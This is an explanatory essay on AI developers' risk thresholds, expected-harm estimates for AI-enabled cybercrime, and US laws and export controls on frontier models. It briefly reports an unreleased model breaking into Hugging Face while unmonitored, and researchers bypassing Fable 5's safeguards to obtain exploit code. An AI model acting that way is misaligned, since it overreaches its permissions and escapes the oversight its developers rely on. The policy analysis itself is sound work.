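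In October, OpenAI released a second Critical model, GPT-6.1 Terra, to ChatGPT subscribers on several plans and to developers. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* reports that it keeps the protections built for Astra and costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. Those prices are one twenty-fifth of what Anthropic set for Mythos Preview. OpenAI's example of a good use for Terra is copying invoices into accounting software. Within two months, a label meant for unprecedented danger applied to an inexpensive model suited to office work. OpenAI has since added GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work.

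### Whether releasing a Critical model was a retreat

*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, June 2025), by five researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that a developer's plans must include refusing to release a model that approaches a threshold of intolerable risk. OpenAI put its models Astra and Terra in its highest danger category and sold them to the public, which looks like a retreat by that standard.

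OpenAI had never promised to withhold a model merely for crossing a threshold. The Seoul commitment was about risks that would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of OpenAI's framework, graded models both before and after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and could keep developing one that scored "high" or below. Even a model that scored "critical" without safeguards could qualify if the safeguards lowered its grade enough.

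OpenAI has, however, loosened its test for whether safeguards are strong enough. In 2023 it planned to run the same ability tests on the safeguarded model and compare the result with a fixed grade. In 2025 it dropped this method as "flawed", with some justification, since a model that refuses every test question gets a low grade even if an attacker could quickly get past the refusals. OpenAI now examines each safeguard separately, which should reveal more, but it replaced the fixed grade with a judgement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

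The old rule would also have made it hard to give outside testers access to Astra's advanced cyber functions, because a model that keeps those functions would not score "medium". Under the current rule, OpenAI can count users' trustworthiness as a safeguard.

OpenAI also did not update its framework before September, although it wrote in 2025 that it expected to do so before any model reached Critical. The example safeguards it listed in 2025 were for High models. *Path to Astra* does say that Critical safeguards must stop malicious users from developing new exploits against important systems, and must quickly contain a model that acts without permission. That arguably satisfies the requirement to specify a standard before development continues. But OpenAI set out those aims in the same post where it announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, so outsiders had no chance to object to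 the standard before the company applied it.

### A model below the line

In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the technical report published with the models, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

Both findings can be true, because a well-funded group might use the model to work faster on a known pathogen and still be unable to make a new one. Much dangerous help falls short of enabling a novel weapon, so a model can be below the CB-2 threshold and still need strict controls. Danger increases gradually, but a threshold reduces it to a yes or no, and the public usually remembers only that answer.

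Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access in nearly the same way, although only one of them had declared its highest threshold crossed. Anthropic kept Mythos 5 for approved users and gave the public the more heavily safeguarded Fable 5, much as OpenAI divided access to Astra. Anthropic's vetting mostly concerns cybersecurity, for which the company had no threshold.

### Vague terms

Whether a model has crossed a threshold often depends on undefined words. OpenAI's Critical level requires exploits in "many" well-defended systems. The expert-led evidence it published for Astra concerned one browser and one operating system, and a reader of the framework cannot tell whether two systems count as "many". OpenAI chose the cautious interpretation this time, but the same wording would have allowed the opposite decision.

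Stelling, Murray and colleagues, at the non-profit SaferAI, found this kind of vagueness throughout the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), they scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, and a company may do more or less in practice. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap with known methods.

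Crossing a threshold now leads to release with safeguards, so vagueness about safeguards matters more than vagueness about ability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" risk. The AI Lab Watch post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* replied that the new sections on safeguards generally did not state how sure the company had to be that the safeguards worked, and concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

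OpenAI argues that tests are imperfect and somebody has to weigh all the evidence. ExploitBench supports this argument, because Astra might already have seen the benchmark's answers, which would have made a rule tied to its score unreliable. The argument is weaker for safeguards. OpenAI could say in advance how long they must withstand skilled attackers, or how quickly its staff must stop an attack, and revise those figures as its methods improve.

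### Companies judging themselves

The company that makes the model also chooses the threshold, runs most of the tests and interprets the results. At OpenAI, the leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group and can reject its advice or decide without it. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision, which a board committee can review and the board can reverse. All of these people work for or oversee a company that earns money by releasing models.

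Newman and colleagues object to companies being the only judges of how dangerous their models are, even when they are open about their findings. In 2025 Google disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning mark for cyberattacks, set below the actual threshold, and that the company had sped up its work on safeguards. Newman and colleagues welcomed the disclosure but found it "chilling" that Google alone decided where the threshold was, whether a model had crossed it and what to do next. They point out that food and drug makers are not allowed to be the only judges of their own products' safety.

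A company can also misjudge its own models in good faith. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the hosting company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). An outside tester might have made the same mistake, but would not have had the same interest in keeping the work moving.

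Developers have responded mainly by giving outsiders access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They can get access to unreleased models, training data and staff. Apollo, for example, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

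In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praised the choice of assessors but argued that the scheme fell short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. The assessors are looking first at how models behave during training and internal use, which is a different question from the one Newman and colleagues raised. OpenAI still decides whether a model has reached High or Critical and whether to release it.

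### Thresholds that change as models approach them

A company that writes its own threshold can rewrite it when a model gets close. Critics can point out that Anthropic removed its cyber category less than two months before it announced Mythos Preview, and that OpenAI announced a rewrite 11 days after it admitted that Astra might be Critical.

OpenAI's 2025 framework is stricter than the 2023 version in some areas and looser in others. In cybersecurity, the 2023 version reserved Critical for a model that could find and exploit flaws "across all software projects". The 2025 version sets a lower threshold, requiring only that the model can do this to "many" well-defended critical systems. Under the old wording, OpenAI might not have had to designate Astra. The change in biology favoured the company, because the definition of Critical no longer includes a model that lets anyone make a known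 biological weapon. OpenAI also moved nuclear risks to a lower tier and removed persuasion from the framework.

Companies sometimes need to revise their thresholds, because a threshold written years before a model can reach it will get some things wrong, and keeping a bad definition protects nobody. Stelling and colleagues accept this, but note that unless a company lists its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot tell whether it has learned something or weakened its commitments. OpenAI published such a list in 2025.

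Most of what OpenAI has said about the coming rewrite concerns new duties. In August, it said it planned to combine monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and security across training and release. It estimated that monitoring alone would use about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers write a structured argument for safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward).

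OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. The company cites GPT-6.1 Astra, which it held back to allow more time to meet its safety standards. But it also says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions, the kind of discretion Stelling and colleagues criticised.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

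OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

The last condition lets the least careful company lower the minimum that OpenAI must meet. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 90 on some scale and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards rated 50. OpenAI could drop to 51 and still be more protective. If the rival then falls to 30, OpenAI could drop to 31. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met it, and comparing its safeguards with those of rivals can make each relaxation look small.

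OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it explained Astra's release. Competitors can also affect its decisions less visibly, because when the Safety Advisory Group judges ordinary safeguards, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create. The framework does not require a public announcement each time this influences the result.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped a pledge to pause development of a model if it did not have adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

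In their defence, the companies argue that one developer cannot make the world safe by stopping alone. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of safety as "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind likewise says its framework will protect society only if other developers take similar precautions. If a careful company pauses while a careless one continues, the public may end up with the careless company's model and fewer people working on defences.

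That is a good reason to seek common rules, but a weaker reason for each company to write an exception into its own. Anthropic's condition makes a pause least likely when several companies are close together, because then none of them has a significant lead. That is also when they are under the most pressure to cut corners.

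## The case for a line drawn at expected harm

Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on "additional expected harm at severe scale" but does not specify how much harm that is. A risk threshold would include a figure, because it sets how likely and how severe a harm may be before the risk becomes unacceptable. A developer therefore has to consider how many people would misuse a model as well as what the model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, makes the case for such limits. One of its examples is a rule that the chance of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

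### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Under US aviation guidance, a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many industries use two limits like these. If a risk falls between them, the operator must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

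Engineers can estimate such small probabilities by breaking an accident down into smaller failures, estimating how likely each one is, and combining the results. In their review of AI risk modelling, Jackson and colleagues trace this method to the Reactor Safety Study, which US nuclear regulators published in 1975.

The limits depend partly on convention. US launch regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast), then replaced them with a limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

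Some regulators also treat one large disaster as worse than many small accidents with the same total number of deaths. Dutch nuclear rules allow a yearly probability of one in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people, but only one in ten million for an accident that kills 100. The second accident is ten times as deadly and has to be 100 times less likely. A limit on expected harm alone would miss this distinction, because a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths has the same expected harm as ten certain deaths.

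### Why the limits should inform decisions without making them

A risk threshold lets a developer measure different dangers in the same unit. A developer that writes its capability thresholds separately might unintentionally accept far more expected damage from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for the developer to decide, once a model is finished, that whatever risk it poses is acceptable. The developer can also choose the cheapest safeguards that keep the risk below the limit.

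But somebody has to estimate the risk, and Koessler and colleagues consider this the main weakness of their proposal. Past incidents provide little data, and the worst outcomes are rare or may never have happened. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about how many attackers there are and what they want. A company also has a reason to produce a low estimate if a high one would block a release.

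They therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator will accept up to $100 million of added damage a year. Analysts estimate that a model able to complete half the steps of a cyberattack would add $40 million, and that one able to complete the whole attack would add $150 million. The developer would set its capability threshold between those two levels of capability and test each new model against it, without needing to re-estimate the world's losses before every release.

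A developer could also compare a model's estimated risk directly with the limit, as other industries usually do. Koessler and colleagues would not yet let this comparison decide the matter alone, but they would give the estimates more weight as the methods improve. For now, exceeding the limit might require the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests with outside assessors.

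### How to calculate expected harm

Anterola and colleagues turned this idea into a calculation for cyberattacks in July 2026. They start with a formula for each type of attack:

Expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

One way to estimate the harm an AI model would add under public access is to calculate the expected harm from each type of attack with and without the model, then add up the differences. Multiplying this total by an exposure factor adjusts it for the form of release. The factor is 1 for public access, less than 1 for more restricted access, and more than 1 for open weights if people can remove the safeguards and build the model into automated tools.

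Suppose criminals attempt a certain attack 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $10 million of damage. The expected harm is $200 million a year. If a publicly available model raises the success rate to 5%, the expected harm rises to $500 million, so the model adds $300 million. If the developer restricts access and cuts exposure to 1% of the public level, the model adds $3 million.

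The factors also multiply each other. If the same model doubled the number of attempts to 2,000, the total would be $1 billion and the added harm $800 million. Doubling the attempts without improving the success rate would add only $200 million.

### The result for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues divide cybercrime into ten types, ranging from mass phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords) to attacks on whole countries. They chose the figures for each type so that losses without AI add up to their baseline of $500 billion a year. They then estimate how much Claude Mythos Preview would add to those losses if anyone could use it. The table shows three of the ten types.

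| Type of attack | Added attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 1.2 | 0.2% | $3 billion | $7 million |

The 60% comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. Most of the other figures are the paper's own assumptions, which it calls priors. The paper describes them as illustrative and says nobody should use them for release decisions without independent validation.

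The ten types add up to $67.9 billion a year in added harm under public access. By the same method, open weights would add about $136 billion, public access with strong safety filters $39 billion, trusted access $0.32 billion, and internal use less than $10 million. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

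Trusted access therefore passes, while public access fails even with filters. But this ranking depends on exposure factors that the authors chose without citing evidence. They assume that trusted access would reduce exposure to 0.1% for the least skilled criminals but only to 9% for the most capable state attackers, who can pose as legitimate customers. If exposure under trusted access were just over three times what they assume, its expected harm would also exceed $1 billion.

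The 1.5% figure is more useful as a target for auditors. They would need to measure how often impostors pass the identity checks, how often users get past refusals and monitoring, and how easily thieves can take over an approved account or steal the weights. Anthropic and OpenAI publish their rules for trusted access, but a developer could follow such rules and still let in too many attackers.

### What drives the total

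About $50 billion of the $67.9 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing, basic malware and ransomware against small firms. The advanced hacking ability that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview contributes much less. GPT-5.5, which finished the simulated attack in two of ten attempts, would add $55.9 billion. A model that never finished it would still add $49.9 billion if the assumptions about common crime stayed the same, and one that always finished it would add about $80 billion.

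The calculation therefore poorly distinguishes a dangerous model from a less dangerous one. Almost any model that helped criminals send 20% more phishing messages would exceed the $1 billion limit. If that assumption is right, developers crossed the limit before Mythos Preview existed. Anterola and colleagues say the capability threshold they propose, based on the same simulated attack, would stand even if their harm figures changed. That makes the threshold less vulnerable to bad estimates, but it also means they did not follow Koessler and colleagues' recommendation to derive it from a limit on harm.

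The $1 billion limit comes from a California law on damage from a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is an annual total made up largely of small crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use the legal figure only as a rough reference, but the mismatch still has a large effect. Only two of their ten attack types have an average cost of $1 billion or more per successful attack. By their figures, public access to Mythos Preview would add about $10 million a year in damage from those two types, or roughly one extra attack of this size every 380 years.

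Koessler and colleagues thought risk thresholds were especially suitable for single events that cause large-scale harm. They were responding to the objection that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its maker to be responsible for every consequence. Mass phishing is serious, but it is much closer to the ordinary misuse of a general technology than the attacks they had in mind are. A developer could reasonably set different limits for the two kinds of harm.

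The total may also be too high because Anterola and colleagues assume that AI does not help defenders. If better defences prevented half the added common crime, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. If they prevented all of it, $18.25 billion would remain.

The cyber estimate may also be too low because it counts only added attempts. It leaves out the harm from existing attackers succeeding more often, which was the source of all the added harm in the earlier example with 1,000 attempts. If existing attackers also reached the success rates that the authors assume for added attempts at the six less advanced types of attack, the estimate would rise by $96.5 billion a year.

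Even the figure based on testing is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the chance of completing a network attack by multiplying the probabilities of its stages, and got 8.4% instead of 60%. They regard the lower figure as a placeholder because most of its inputs come from a different kind of attack. Using the lower figure would reduce the total only to about $52 billion, because common crime makes up so much of that total.

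They are most confident that public access would add more than $1 billion, because this holds whether the world's losses without AI are $100 billion or $1 trillion. It also holds if defences stop all the added common crime, or if the 8.4% success rate is correct. But if both of those were true and the losses without AI were $100 billion, public access would add only about $0.55 billion. That combination is extreme, so the conclusion is fairly robust within the model, though changing one input at a time makes it look more certain than it is.

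### Why biology has no number

Anterola and colleagues tried to do the same calculation for biological weapons but decided not to publish a figure. Analysts can check cybersecurity estimates against breach reports and crime surveys. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often a whole attack succeeds, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but they have no results to test their estimates against.

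Biological attacks have several stages, and the chance of success is the product of the chances at each one. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of making a workable plan and a one in 10,000 chance of completing everything that follows. A model that guarantees a workable plan doubles the overall chance, but only from one in 20,000 to one in 10,000. Most tests of models' biological ability measure knowledge and planning. The later stages need materials and practical skill, and there is no agreed test of how much AI helps with them.

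Counting only one of the methods available to an attacker could make a model look safer than it is. An attacker who can try two independent methods for one stage, each with a 10% chance of working, has a 19% chance of getting through it, so leaving one out would nearly halve the estimated risk at that stage. AI-controlled laboratory equipment and biological design tools may also weaken the practical barriers, so a low estimate could soon be out of date.

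Existing studies cover different parts of the problem. In 2024 the research organisation RAND found no statistically significant difference between attack plans made with the internet alone and those made with both the internet and a language model. RAND judged whole plans, so the result does not show how much AI helps at each stage, and the models it tested were much weaker than today's. Anthropic's trials cover more of the process, but outsiders cannot repeat them. Anterola and colleagues conclude that developers first need a standard way for experts to estimate the effect of AI on each stage.

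### A model that updates itself with evidence

A single total like $67.9 billion doesn't show how uncertain its inputs are. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose a method that does. They object that most companies treat capability thresholds as yes-or-no tests, often vaguely defined. A few have been more exact. Magic, which develops coding models, set its cyber threshold at a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's costs.

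Jackson and colleagues would replace the yes-or-no judgment with a Bayesian network, a diagram of the causes of a risk. Each node in the diagram represents something that can vary, such as whether a model can write convincing phishing emails. An arrow between two nodes means one affects the probability of the other. Analysts fill in the probabilities from tests, past incidents and expert opinion, and the network recalculates the rest whenever they add new evidence.

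Suppose analysts think there is a 40% chance that a new model can write convincing phishing emails. A phishing campaign has a 20% chance of success if the model can write them and a 10% chance if it can't, so the overall chance is 14%. The analysts run a test that models with this ability pass 90% of the time and other models pass 20%. If the model passes, the chance that it has the ability rises from 40% to 75%, and the campaign's chance of success rises from 14% to 17.5%. The analysts can use the result of an imperfect test this way without treating it as final.

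The network can also include defences, which the $67.9 billion estimate leaves out. A developer could add a node for email filtering and estimate how much the risk would fall with better filters. The developer could state its limit as a probability, such as a 5% chance that added damage exceeds $1 billion in a year. Jackson and colleagues do not propose a particular limit, and recommend starting with small networks built for narrow questions.

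The method becomes harder to use as the network grows. A node with ten possible causes, each either present or absent, may need 1,024 probabilities. A standard Bayesian network also cannot directly represent a loop, such as attackers adapting to a new defence and defenders responding in turn. Jackson and colleagues discuss these limits in a workshop paper. They come from both this project and SaferAI, which developed the scenario method that Anterola and colleagues adapted, and they regard the two methods as complementary. The scenario method follows particular attacks in more detail, while the network shows how causes depend on one another.

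Those dependencies matter for the cyber estimate. Criminals sometimes use stolen passwords to launch ransomware attacks, but Anterola and colleagues treat the two crimes as separate and add their costs together. A network could represent the connection, but the analysts would still need data or another expert's guess to estimate its strength.

### Does a guess become worse when it is written down?

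Critics can fairly object that multiplying guesses produces a figure more precise than anything that went into it. The 1.5% exposure target rises to about 7% if annual losses without AI are $100 billion and falls to about 0.7% if they are $1 trillion. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company could choose inputs that give the result it wants, "with an added veneer of plausibility". Officials without the expertise to check the calculation might trust it more than an executive's opinion.

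Proponents reply that companies already make these judgements without writing them down. Any company that releases a model accepts some increase in risk, for example a 0.01% higher chance that somebody will obtain a biological weapon. Leaving out the figure does not remove the risk, and it prevents others from questioning the decision.

The reply is only partly right, because a release decision implies a range of probabilities rather than a specific one. The earlier discussion of staged release used a model that would bring 10 units of benefit if harmless and 100 units of harm if dangerous. Releasing it immediately is better than never releasing it if the probability of danger is below about 9%. A developer can sensibly make that choice without knowing whether the probability is 1% or 8%, and inventing a figure of 4% would not improve the decision.

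The closer a developer's estimate of expected harm is to the limit, the more precise it needs to be. Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm from public access at nearly 70 times their limit, so most errors would not change the conclusion that it exceeds the limit. Their estimate for trusted access is about a third of the limit, but an error in one unmeasured factor could mean that the actual harm is above it. For this reason, they make strong claims only about public access.

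Readers can also find the flaws in a written estimate. Anterola and colleagues published their inputs, so anyone can see that phishing and other common crimes dominate the total and that it omits the gain to existing attackers. Nobody can similarly check OpenAI's judgement that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Estimates are worth publishing if they include their inputs, since a total alone would deserve little trust.

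Experience might eventually correct the inputs, though probably not soon. The estimate for public access with safety filters implies that one model would increase the world's cybercrime losses by about 8%. That is a large amount of money but a small change in a total that analysts know only to within a factor of ten. Annual surveys using the same method might detect the rise but could not easily show that AI caused it. Jackson and colleagues' workshop found that the usual databases of software flaws do not record whether AI helped to exploit them, and that estimates of damage vary widely between sources. As more criminals use AI, it will also become harder to measure a baseline for crime without it.

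Independent assessors could make estimates of expected harm harder to manipulate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different people to estimate different stages of an attack, so that no one assessor can easily steer the total towards a preferred answer. That would improve the estimate, but people would still disagree about how much harm to accept in return for a model's benefits. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally decide this, because regulators have more legitimacy than the companies and better incentives to protect people who might be harmed.

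## The case for a line drawn by law

A legislature can set a limit on acceptable harm with an authority that no company has, and can bind every developer to it. Lawmakers have so far defined dangerous AI models by their abilities, by the computing power used to train them, or by the size of the disaster they might help cause. Most of these rules require developers to report and prepare, but let them decide whether to release a model. The US government used export law to force a model off the market in June 2026.

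### Who should judge the product

Even an honest developer with accurate figures can have a good business reason to release a model that does more harm than good. Suppose a release would earn the developer $3 billion and be worth another $1 billion to its users, but has a 1% chance of enabling an attack that costs other people $500 billion. The expected damage is $5 billion, so the release would leave society $1 billion worse off on average. If courts could make the developer pay only a tenth of the damage, the release would still be worth an expected $2.5 billion to the developer.

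In other industries, the government does some of the safety checks. US officials crash cars into walls with dummies inside and publish the results, according to an Associated Press story published by Independent en Español as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. Officials may also know things about attackers that a company cannot. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports Congressman Josh Gottheimer's argument that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

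The problems at the US government's AI testing centre are at least as strong a reason to spend more on it as to leave release decisions to companies. The case against government control starts with how little the government has spent on expertise. The centre, part of the Commerce Department, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. According to Independent en Español, it hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed them within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its research.

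The worry that officials will use their power for other purposes is harder to answer. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings. Officials could also use their power to favour companies as well as punish them. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, warns that large developers could capture the process, so that only a few models get through.

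### The "dual-use foundation model"

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, gave the US government its first definition of a "dual-use foundation model". The order also dealt with privacy, discrimination and competition, as AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy, summarises. A model met the definition if it had at least tens of billions of parameters, had learned from broad data, generally without human labels, and was useful in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. The order gave three examples of such risks:

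- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in many kinds of target
- escaping human control through deception or concealment

A model met the definition of "dual-use" even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities. This rule makes sense if the aim is to identify models that would be dangerous without their safeguards, because users can get around refusals and thieves can steal the weights.

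The order required companies to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and what they found when they attacked their own models in tests. It did not ban anything. The rule would work badly as a ban on release, because developers would have little reason to build safeguards that could never change the outcome. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

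### Counting computation

"Very well" and "serious risk" are too vague for a company to know whether it must file a report. Executive Order 14110 therefore applied its reporting duties, until officials worked out a better test, to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (additions and multiplications). The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

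The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities.

Developers can calculate this number before they start training. For most language models, a good approximation is:

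Training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens in the training data

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American one. No one has to agree about what the model might do, and an auditor can check the operation count against the number of chips and how long they ran. Small companies and universities can usually tell at once that they are exempt.

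A legal threshold based on training computation becomes less effective as developers learn to do more with less. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight months, and a dangerous ability first appears today at 10^26 operations. After two years, the same ability would take 1.25 × 10^25 operations, and eight months later it would take 6.25 × 10^24, which is below both legal thresholds. Developers can also reduce the training computation needed by training a small model on a larger one's answers, or by letting a finished model spend longer on each problem. Narrow models can be dangerous with far less training. MegaSyn, for example, designed toxins on a 2015 laptop.

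A fixed threshold of 10^26 operations also covers more harmless models over time, because more ordinary products exceed it as computing gets cheaper. The price of using a model is no better as a guide to danger, since OpenAI rated its inexpensive GPT-6.1 Terra as Critical in cybersecurity.

Training computation is still useful for deciding which models deserve a closer look. Both laws used it that way, and neither treated crossing the threshold as proof of danger. But as training becomes more efficient, regulators would have to either lower the threshold, which brings in more small developers, or rely increasingly on tests of what models can do.

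### Catastrophe in state law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, combines a figure for computation with a definition of disaster. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of the following:

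- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, carried out by the model without meaningful human oversight
- the model evading the control of its developer or user

The definition, from which Anterola and colleagues took their $1 billion limit, gives a size for the disaster but no probability. A developer that thinks its model has a one in 10,000 chance of contributing to such an incident cannot tell from the definition whether it may release the model, though in practice it may. The law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* explains that SB 53 requires large developers to assess and reduce these risks, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers, but does not explicitly prohibit the release of a model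 that poses such risks. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about a millionth of the $965 billion at which investors recently valued Anthropic.

New York's legislature originally went further. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Courts could have weighed a model's benefits and safeguards when deciding whether a risk was unreasonable, as they do with other products, but a developer could not have known in advance how a court would rule. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and replaced most of the bill with provisions close to California's. The law takes effect in January 2027.

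### The recall of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of Project Glasswing partners. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

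Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. A company in Ohio with only American staff lost Fable, as did any software that called the model automatically. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

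Export law let the government move quickly. The department can tell a single company by letter that a product now needs a licence, without first publishing a rule, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual forms of court review. The department had never settled which AI technologies to control after its 2018 consultation, but it could act against one model without a general answer.

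The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers reported that the model identified several software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. Politico reported that the administration had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted (cited in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

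On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the less guarded version, to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the conditions in a letter described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

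Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to block the reported technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) puts the classifier's success rate above 99%. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and sends them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Within days, some users complained that Fable had become worse at coding and would not answer basic biology questions.

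### Whether the evidence justified the order

The government gave Anthropic only verbal evidence at first, and most of what the public knows about the Amazon report comes from Anthropic. The company argued that the report showed nothing new. It repeated the work with weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and they found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

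This argument from marginal risk is strong if the tests are right, because removing Fable could not stop people from doing something that a dozen other models would help them do. Anthropic also said it had set Fable's safeguards to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin. By its account, the bypass reached only this margin, so it exposed none of the abilities that made Mythos dangerous.

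The government could reply that the bypass mattered as a warning, because a broader one could have given the public the abilities that Anthropic reserved for vetted users. Anthropic itself had said that somebody would probably eventually find a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. Officials also feared that the armed forces and spies of China and Russia would use the technology, and the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. If the feared harm is that large, it can be reasonable to act before anyone has proved the danger.

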